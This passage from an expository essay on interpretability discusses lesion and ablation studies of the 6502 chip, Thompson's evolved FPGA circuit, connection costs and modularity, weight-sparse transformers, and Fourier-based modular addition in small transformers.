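Jonas and Kording analysed the wiring around three registers with an algorithm that groups transistors by their pattern of connections. One group contained transistors that store a value in step with the chip's clock. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. The groups are real, but these descriptions came from people who already knew the chip, not from the algorithm. Biologists are in a similar position with the worm *C. elegans*. They have had a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system since 1986 but still cannot fully explain how it turns sensation into behaviour (Seol, 2026, *The Giant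 Hippocampus*).

A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of some property, such as the angle of a line. To draw such curves for transistors, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. They then plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors switched much more often at certain brightnesses. The study shows five of them, none of which is directly related to the brightness of the next pixel. These patterns probably arose because both the brightness and the transistors' activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

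Correlations between pairs of transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch at the same moment. Variables can depend strongly on each other even when the correlations between pairs are weak. For example, an exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, the output has no correlation with either of them, yet the two together determine it completely. Neuroscientists often use similar statistics from recordings of neurons to draw conclusions about how the neurons interact.

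Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over larger areas, as brain scanners do. The averages had rhythms that differed between areas and looked much like brain rhythms, although on the chip they are by-products of the computation. They then applied Granger causality, a test of whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another. It correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits (which record, for instance, whether a result was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that receives the ALU's results. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers, and someone who did not know the chip could not have told this error from the correct findings.

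The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors together. It describes many signals as mixtures of a few. If X is a table with one row per transistor and one column per moment, the method approximates X as closely as possible by the product WH of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. With six components, H contains six signals that vary over time, and W contains the amount of each signal in each transistor. Each component is a direction in the chip's activity space, much like a feature direction in a neural network.

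Jonas and Kording compared the six signals with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two of the six followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that determines whether the processor reads from memory or writes to it. These are high-level variables, and the method found them without anyone choosing a transistor in advance. But they explain little about how the processor adds numbers or decodes instructions. Jonas and Kording had also picked the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result, and they could name the signals only because they had the list of 25. They suggest that the method missed so much because it cannot represent nonlinear relations or a hierarchy, and because starting up three games uses only part of what the chip can do.

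### Lesions and the "Donkey Kong transistor"

Researchers use lesion studies to find out which abilities an animal loses when part of its brain is damaged. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game still ran far enough to draw its first picture.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
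| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

The figures for none and all three match those in Jonas and Kording's 2016 preprint. The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, and the published paper does not explain the difference.

If removing one of the 186 transistors stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, a neuroscientist might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple functions that any program can use.

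A single logic gate shows how the mistake arises. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. In chips like the 6502, the gate has two transistors in a row between the output and ground. Each input switches one of them on, and when both are on, the output drops to 0. If the transistor for input A is stuck on, the gate behaves as if A were always 1.

| Input A | Input B | Healthy gate | Gate with A's transistor stuck on |
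|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The damage matters in only one case out of four. Suppose that only Donkey Kong, of the three games, produces this case before its first picture and at a moment when the gate's output affects the game. The lesion will then stop only Donkey Kong, although the gate has no more to do with Donkey Kong than with any other program. A fourth game that produced the same case under the same conditions would fail too. Jonas and Kording had a fourth game, Asteroids, but left it out because it did not reliably produce pictures.

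The 1,565 lesions that had no effect do not prove that the chip could work without those transistors. Some of the transistors may be needed only for instructions that none of the games used while starting up. Removing others may have degraded the picture without preventing it from appearing, which the study would have counted as no loss of function.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and one lesion result is usually compatible with several roles. The stuck transistor is causally relevant to Donkey Kong, and its causal role is to take part in a NAND operation.

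The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made fun of this style of research in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), which inspired the chip study. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios from close range and recording which damaged component goes with which fault. This would produce a catalogue of components that matter. But a radio goes silent without its power supply, its loudspeaker or one of many wires, so the catalogue would not explain how the radio separates one station from another. Lazebnik proposed that someone understands a radio when they can fix a broken one, which requires knowing what each component should receive and pass on.

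### The game as a virtual machine

The search for a Donkey Kong transistor also mixes up two levels, software and hardware. A game is a list of instructions stored in a memory chip outside the processor. The 6502 carries out whatever instructions it receives, so the same adder can move a character in one game and keep the score in another.

Long before the chip study, the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman described the relation between these levels in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002). He uses the term virtual machine for a machine whose parts are pieces of information and operations on them, such as a chess program or a word processor. A virtual machine needs a physical machine to run on, but its parts need not correspond in any simple way to physical parts. The same chess program can run on very different hardware. Even on one computer, the operating system may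 move a program's data around in memory while the program runs.

Conversely, one physical event can belong to different processes in different virtual machines. Suppose a processor adds 1 to a byte that contains 65. In a game, the byte may be a score, which rises to 66. In a word processor, it may be the letter A, which becomes B because the standard code for letters assigns 65 to A and 66 to B. The transistors do the same thing both times, and only the rest of the program determines whether the event changes a score or a letter.

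Sloman still considers virtual machines real. A move in a chess program can cause the program to reply and the screen to change, even though "checkmate" has no definition in terms of physics. On this view, "the player has lost a life" is a real state of a game that has effects, and it is a valid high-level unit. An analyst would look for it in the program and its variables, as when reverse engineering binaries.

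In one sense, a game on a simple console like the Atari does have a physical location, because its instructions are stored in its cartridge. Damage to that cartridge would affect only that game, but Jonas and Kording damaged only the processor, which all the games share.

### What made the chip understandable

The people who understand the 6502 started from its design and their own training, not from recordings. A small team designed the chip in a few years and gave each module a name and a purpose, and engineers can still look up what each area of the silicon does. They also know in advance what components a processor is likely to have, because electrical engineering students learn to build registers and adders from logic gates.

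This knowledge makes the remaining work manageable. A one-bit adder has three inputs (two digits and a carry from the column to the right), so eight tests establish everything it does. An eight-bit adder has 17 inputs and 131,072 possible combinations. An engineer who knows that it is a chain of eight one-bit adders, and where each one begins and ends, needs only eight tests for each, 64 in all, plus a check of the connections between them.

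Jonas and Kording list several things that would have helped them, including control over exactly which code the processor was running, which would have made lesions much more informative. A program that only adds and a program that only copies bytes both need the circuits that fetch and decode instructions, so damage to most of those circuits would stop both programs. Lesions that spoil only the addition would point to the adder, and the wrong sums would show which digit was affected. Booting a game, by contrast, uses many operations at once and gives a single yes-or-no result.

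A theory of the chip's parts would also have helped. Jonas and Kording write that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for one. They think testing a proposed structure is fairly easy, but thinking of the right one is hard. They would also have liked methods that explicitly look for hierarchies or combine data from several different processors.

### Replies to the study

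Jonas and Kording see no reason why the methods should work better on brains than on the chip. They agree with the common objection that brains and chips are very different. Brains are noisy, massively parallel products of evolution, and a large mammal's brain has far more specialised areas than a 6502. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, free of noise and completely open to experiment.

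Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, gives a more specific version of the reply. A damaged processor tends either to run or to crash, whereas damage to neurons often changes behaviour slightly. He describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons in the brains of zebrafish larvae while the fish swam against an apparent current. They then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity correlated with swimming. The effects varied widely, and losing one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Such graded effects contain more information than a crash. Benster still doubts that lesions alone would explain how a fish's brain works, just as they did not explain the chip.

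Brains, unlike chips, can also recover from damage. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but permanently destroying it caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region. The ability to recover makes brain lesions harder to interpret, which somewhat weakens the first reply.

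Another answer is to design better interventions. Benster suggests starting with one transistor, setting its inputs and measuring its output. The next step is to study small groups of transistors until the logic gates become clear, then adders and other modules. This would probably work on the 6502, because its modules have definite inputs and outputs. He admits that nobody knows whether the brain has modules of that kind, so the procedure might not extend beyond single neurons.

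An experiment on mice, which Hu and colleagues also describe, shows that interventions can succeed without a complete parts list. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons are active in both halves of a region at the front of its brain. The experimenters considered three possible arrangements: each half might sustain this activity by itself, both might hold separate copies, or each might depend on the other. They chose lesions that would distinguish between these. When they briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either half can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. The lesions of the chip, by contrast, did not test any particular idea of what a transistor was for.

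### Ablation and probing in neural networks

Interpretability researchers use many of the same methods under different names. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) equates ablation with the lesion studies of neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a standard way of reading information from brain scans. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a large literature on what single neurons in networks respond to, and these studies correspond to tuning curves. The warnings from the chip therefore apply directly. *Causal Abstraction* shows how little an ablation tests by itself, since the hypothesis behind it needs only an input, an output and a yes-or-no variable for whether the part is intact, and doesn't specify what the part computes.

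Seol, an independent researcher, is much more pessimistic, arguing that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that interpretability researchers repeat the mistake with attention maps, probes and activation patching. Seol also argues that if 3,510 transistors could not be interpreted, a model with 175 billion parameters can only be harder. The point about theory is sound, and Jonas and Kording make it themselves. But only a certain set of methods failed on the 6502, which engineers understand very well. Unlike the methods in the study, activation patching can test a definite hypothesis. On the chip, a researcher could copy the eight bits of a suspected register from one run into another and predict the next sum. Jonas and Kording did not try anything like this.

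The comparison is weakest on hardware and software. In Olah's analogy, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture and the program to its weights. Jonas and Kording damaged the processor, whereas a researcher who ablates a neuron removes part of what training put into the network, which is closer to damaging the game's cartridge. So a neuron could serve only one task, even though no transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Ablation can still mislead, because a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. A neuron that matters for one of three test tasks may perform a general operation that the other two did not need. Testing the neuron on tasks that were not used to find it can help settle the question, as a fourth game could have done for the chip.

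Networks also compensate for damage, as brains do. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later parts of the model partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of redundancy as a basic problem for causal methods. If several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, researchers can find several incompatible explanations for it, all well supported by interventions.

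The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance. *Dead Salmons* reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights and no training. A probe on its activations could distinguish positive from negative film reviews to some extent, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a review contains. Standard methods had missed parts that were present on the chip, whereas this probe appeared to find a representation that training had never produced. *Dead Salmons* recommends also running each method on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results, which is easy to do with a network but impossible with a brain.

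Some researchers have moved beyond asking whether a damaged model still works. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes comparing a damaged model's errors with those of stroke patients, which doctors have observed for 150 years. It treats a match as evidence that the damaged component performs computations related to those of the corresponding brain area. The type of error is more informative than a crash, but different faults can produce the same error, so a match is modest evidence about the computation. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that lesions show which of a model's parameters are necessary for predicting people's brain activity. It explicitly does not infer that the brain uses the same algorithm.

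Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think the chip study failed because its methods did not take advantage of how regularly a chip responds to manipulation. They argue that language models are easy to manipulate, because anyone can write a prompt, and that researchers should make more use of this. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher but had trouble encoding with it. Such a prompt comes close to the controlled code that Jonas and Kording wished for, since it can make a model repeat one narrow task. But it does not show where in the network the task takes place, so researchers would still have to combine it with ablation or patching. They also need an idea of what to look for. Someone who searches a chip for an adder knows exactly what binary addition requires, but nobody has written such a specification for most of what a language model does.

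## An evolved circuit that nobody divided into parts

Engineers can find the adder in a 6502 because its designers put one there. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that evolved by trial and error on a reprogrammable chip, so nobody had decided what parts it should have. Thompson could read every setting of the chip, much as researchers can read every weight of a neural network, but the settings didn't identify the circuit's parts.

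The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections depend on the contents of a memory. A computer can turn the chip into a different circuit by rewriting the memory. Thompson's chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell exchanged signals with its four neighbours. It could compute any logical function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described a whole circuit.

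The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, both square waves, which switch between high and low. It had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. With a clock, a circuit could do this easily by counting the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes less than five nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people expected the experiment to fail.

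### Five thousand generations

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one onto the chip and measured how well the resulting circuit did the task. It then produced the next 50 strings as follows:

- It kept the best string unchanged.
- It picked parents for the other 49 by rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one.
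- With a probability of 0.7, it joined the beginning of one parent's string to the end of another's.
- It flipped each bit with a small probability, which came to 2.7 mutations per string on average.

In each test, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If i_t is the reading for burst t, the score was proportional to

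|k₁ × (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz bursts)|

Because of the absolute value, either tone could produce the high output. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂, which were nearly equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. In earlier attempts, he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those attempts failed, and he concluded that the score has to reflect very small improvements.

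The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit more or less copied its input, and by generation 650 its output stayed high most of the time for the slower tone. The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the program for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

As the circuit evolved, its output went through waveforms that a digital designer would find absurd. The manufacturer intended the cells to work as logic gates, with every signal settling at 0 or 1. But a gate is a group of transistors that can also hold intermediate voltages or oscillate. The algorithm scored only the output, so it kept any physical behaviour that improved the score.

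Human designers can't work like this because, as Thompson notes, they would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit. They have to divide the work instead, as the makers of a radio do. A year earlier, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands wrote that many complex systems either have no such division or have one that isn't obvious. Someone who has looked for parts and found none usually can't tell which is true.

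### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

To find out which of the 100 cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of connections that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and connections were on one. He then ran a program that picked a cell at random, fixed ("clamped") its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit still worked, the program left the clamp in place and tried another cell. This is a form of ablation in which the clamps accumulate. It left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

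Clamping any one of a few cells in one corner had too little effect for the automatic test to detect, but clamping all of them made the output noticeably worse. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Lesioning one part at a time, as Jonas and Kording did in the 6502, can miss such parts, which is why the damage has to accumulate.

The circuit worked less well when Thompson clamped some of the 32 cells, even though no path of connections led from them to the output. Anyone relying on the wiring diagram alone would have discarded these cells, which he shaded grey. Clamping one of them severely disrupted the circuit, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. He suspected that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

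The circuit also depended on its surroundings. The frequencies at which the output switched changed when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. A logic-gate description can't explain these differences because it treats every region of the chip as identical.

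### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

In a fuller analysis published in 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell argued that an evolved system may not divide clearly into functional parts. In that case, they said, analysts should ask precise questions about the system instead of pursuing the vague aim of "understanding" it. Their main question was whether the circuit would keep working. Each test during evolution had lasted only five seconds, and even a simple system can behave normally for a long time and then change suddenly and permanently.

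They began by drawing the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate, and labelled three parts of the diagram A, B and C. The diagram contained feedback loops, which digital designers allow only with a clock or some other coordination. In many of the gates, a single input could fix the output. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 whenever one input is 0. When the input to the whole circuit was high, a cascade of these gates broke every loop in A and B, and both parts settled at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplied the output, fed its own signal back to itself without inverting it, so it normally held its last value.

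The output changed only when the input dropped from high to low, and a single pulse was enough to change it. After a short pulse the output went high, and after a long one it went low, within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. A square wave is high for half of each cycle, so the pulses lasted 50 microseconds for the faster tone and 500 for the slower one. (The online text of the 1999 article has milliseconds here, which does not fit the tones.)

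The circuit was therefore measuring the length of a pulse even though nothing seemed to happen inside it during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it. Power consumption returned to its resting level during the pulse. They monitored at least one signal from each loop while the circuit was working and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for signals too brief to observe from outside, and it detected none.

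Next, they simulated the circuit's logic diagram with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never did the task. They also built a copy from separate chips to match the diagram, and it did not work either. Sloman's chess program, by contrast, can run on very different hardware.

The circuit's ancestors provided a better clue. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the lower rate. Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit. Parts B and C use differences in the first 100 nanoseconds of these oscillations to set the output, and C then keeps the output steady while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate.

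A simulation reproduced this stage. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial, which explained the grey cells' influence. These cells all lie on or next to the paths of those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to interfering with the cells.

They could not explain why A starts to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one. Some physical property of the chip must change during the pulse while every signal stays constant. They ruled out signals circulating in the loops, heat from the circuit itself, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges.

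They could still answer their question about reliability. They considered long-term faults highly unlikely because every high half-cycle returns all the gates to the same fixed state. This is a good argument about the gates, but it leaves a small gap because whatever records the pulse length in A evidently survives the reset.

In Thompson and Layzell's analysis, the circuit partly divides into units. Part A retains a trace of the pulse's length and turns it into an oscillation, B and C convert the oscillation into an answer, and C stores the answer. One can describe these roles without knowing how A keeps time. But their definition also requires the parts to interact largely independently of the mechanisms inside them, and these parts don't. An engineer could not replace A with another kind of timer, because B and C rely on the exact form of A's first oscillations and on delays of a few nanoseconds.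 The boundary between B and C is also less certain than the one around A, since the explanation treats B and C together.

### Changing goals and costly connections

In Thompson's experiment, the task never changed and there was no penalty for connections. Other researchers have changed one of these conditions and got networks with much clearer parts.

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. One task used a "retina" of eight pixels, with certain patterns counting as objects on the left and right halves. Suppose the goal is first to detect whether both sides contain an object, and later whether either side does. A network with a separate part for each side has to change only the step that combines their outputs, while a network that mixes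 the two sides may have to change almost everywhere. Goals that changed in this way produced modular networks, and fixed goals generally did not.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, questioned how much of the modularity in nature this can explain, because it is unclear how many environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough. They tested a selection pressure that does not require the environment to change. Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to use, so selection may favour networks with fewer and shorter connections.

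The networks evolved on the retina task, with the fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance mattered more, because the algorithm included connection cost in selection only a quarter of the time.

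They compared the networks using Q, a standard measure of modularity. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance, with the network divided into modules in whichever way makes Q highest. For example, two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, six of them inside the triangles. That share is 0.86, and the share expected by chance is 0.5, so Q is 0.36.

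| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

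The third row is the best evidence of functional units because it shows that single neurons held the answers to the two subproblems. Evolution had produced something like the variables "object on the left" and "object on the right".

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not favour modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

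Several control experiments supported connection cost as the cause. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have the same effect, and neither did mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results.

A high Q does not prove that a network's modules do separate jobs, so researchers still have to test what each module does. In another experiment, the networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Connection costs increased modularity there too, although less than on the original task. Even on the original task, 44 per cent of the runs with a connection cost did not put the two sides in separate modules.

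Connection costs can also produce modules within modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that networks with connection costs became both modular and hierarchical, while networks without them did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks. Besides connection costs and changing goals, specialization can also cause modularity. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that regulate each other. When selection favored new patterns of gene activity in particular body structures or conditions, modules appeared as a by-product, apparently because they reduced interference between groups of genes.

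### Transformers with mostly zero weights

The retina networks had at most 23 neurons, including the inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related idea on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

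They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. When they froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance dropped sharply.

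One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons or similar elements) and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote, single or double, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons therefore hold separate variables, one for where the quote is and one for what kind it is.

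Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It produces a signal at each opening bracket and averages it over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket contributes 1, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.05 after 40, which is less than the 0.1 of a flat list after ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than ablation alone, because nobody had looked for the error before.

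Researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending roughly one researcher-day on each. The parts used for closing strings had 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task used only nine of them, so these parts may have other functions too. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

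A replication of the study, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". For example, the search could find a small set of nodes that does the task when all other nodes are frozen at their average, even though the full model does the task differently. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing nodes this way is an imperfect test.

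*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, which avoids having to choose a circuit. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, far more than in dense ones. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so interpreting single weights does not yet group them into larger units.

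The main obstacle to wider use is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single. When they carried this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

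## Inferring a network's units from the mathematics of modular addition

For networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have the kind of theory that Jonas and Kording wished for with the 6502, because mathematicians understand the task completely. This theory helped researchers find variables inside a small transformer.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. If p is 12, then 7 + 8 gives 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to do this with p = 113. The network received each number as a bare label, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent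 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Like Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network, this one had learned something that applied beyond its training examples.

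### Numbers as angles

Remainders go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock. If we place the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30 degrees apart, then 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. To add 7 and 8, we add their angles, which gives 450 degrees. That is one full turn plus 90 degrees, and the number at 90 degrees is 3.

A network can store an angle as two activations, its cosine and its sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two standard identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

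- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the example, 7 is stored as (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 as (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network can compare this point with the position of each candidate c. For inputs a and b, the score of c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here 2π is a full turn in radians, and k is a whole number called the frequency. A cosine is at most 1, and this one equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. In the example, with k = 1, the right answer, 3, scores 1, and its neighbours 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

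The frequency determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. With k = 5, each step is 150 degrees instead of 30. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours are now far from it, so adding the scores from both circles separates the candidates better.

| Answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

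The right answer's lead over the next-highest answer grows from 0.13 to 1. With p = 113, any single frequency would give it a lead of only about 0.0015, so a network needs several frequencies.

The mathematics therefore suggests a short list of units to look for: the cosines and sines of a, b and a + b at a few frequencies. Another clue came from Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, who had noticed early on that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed, and rotation around a circle explained what these waves were for.

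### Evidence in the weights

A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embeddings of the input numbers, each a list of 128 activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores had the same five frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, made up almost all of this table of weights, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. When the researchers measured the neurons' activations along these directions, they found the cosines and sines of a + b, as the identities predict. These functions accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each direction.

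The ten directions are high-level units of the kind that hold information, and none of them lies along a single neuron. The neurons still specialised to some extent. For 433 of the 512, a formula with one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. The neurons thus formed groups by frequency, such as the 44 at frequency 14, and the neurons in each group together represented a cosine and a sine.

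The researchers tested the units by ablation, measuring the network's loss, which is the error that training reduces. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep the neurons' activity only along the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
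| Remove the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm, as expected from the algorithm. The network did slightly better without the parts that were not in the algorithm.

The same units also explained the delay in learning. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and without them, across the training run. The circular algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers. This is independent evidence for the units, because they explained the delay as well as the final behaviour from which the researchers had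 inferred them.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks would learn the algorithm described above, which they called the Clock. The Clock multiplies values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*. Attention makes this possible because the weights it gives to the values it combines are calculated from the input. They therefore also trained transformers with constant attention, which could only add the two embeddings before passing them to the MLP. These networks also solved the task, with p = 59.

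Their procedure, the Pizza, uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the 12-number circle, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint is in the direction of 225 degrees. The pairs 1 and 2, and 0 and 3, also add up to 3, and their midpoints are at 45 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with the answer 3 lie on one straight line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The disc therefore has 24 slices, like a pizza, with two opposite slices for each answer.

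To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling 45° gives 90°, and doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same position as 90°. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t. A ReLU layer can easily compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained networks used a more complicated version of this formula.

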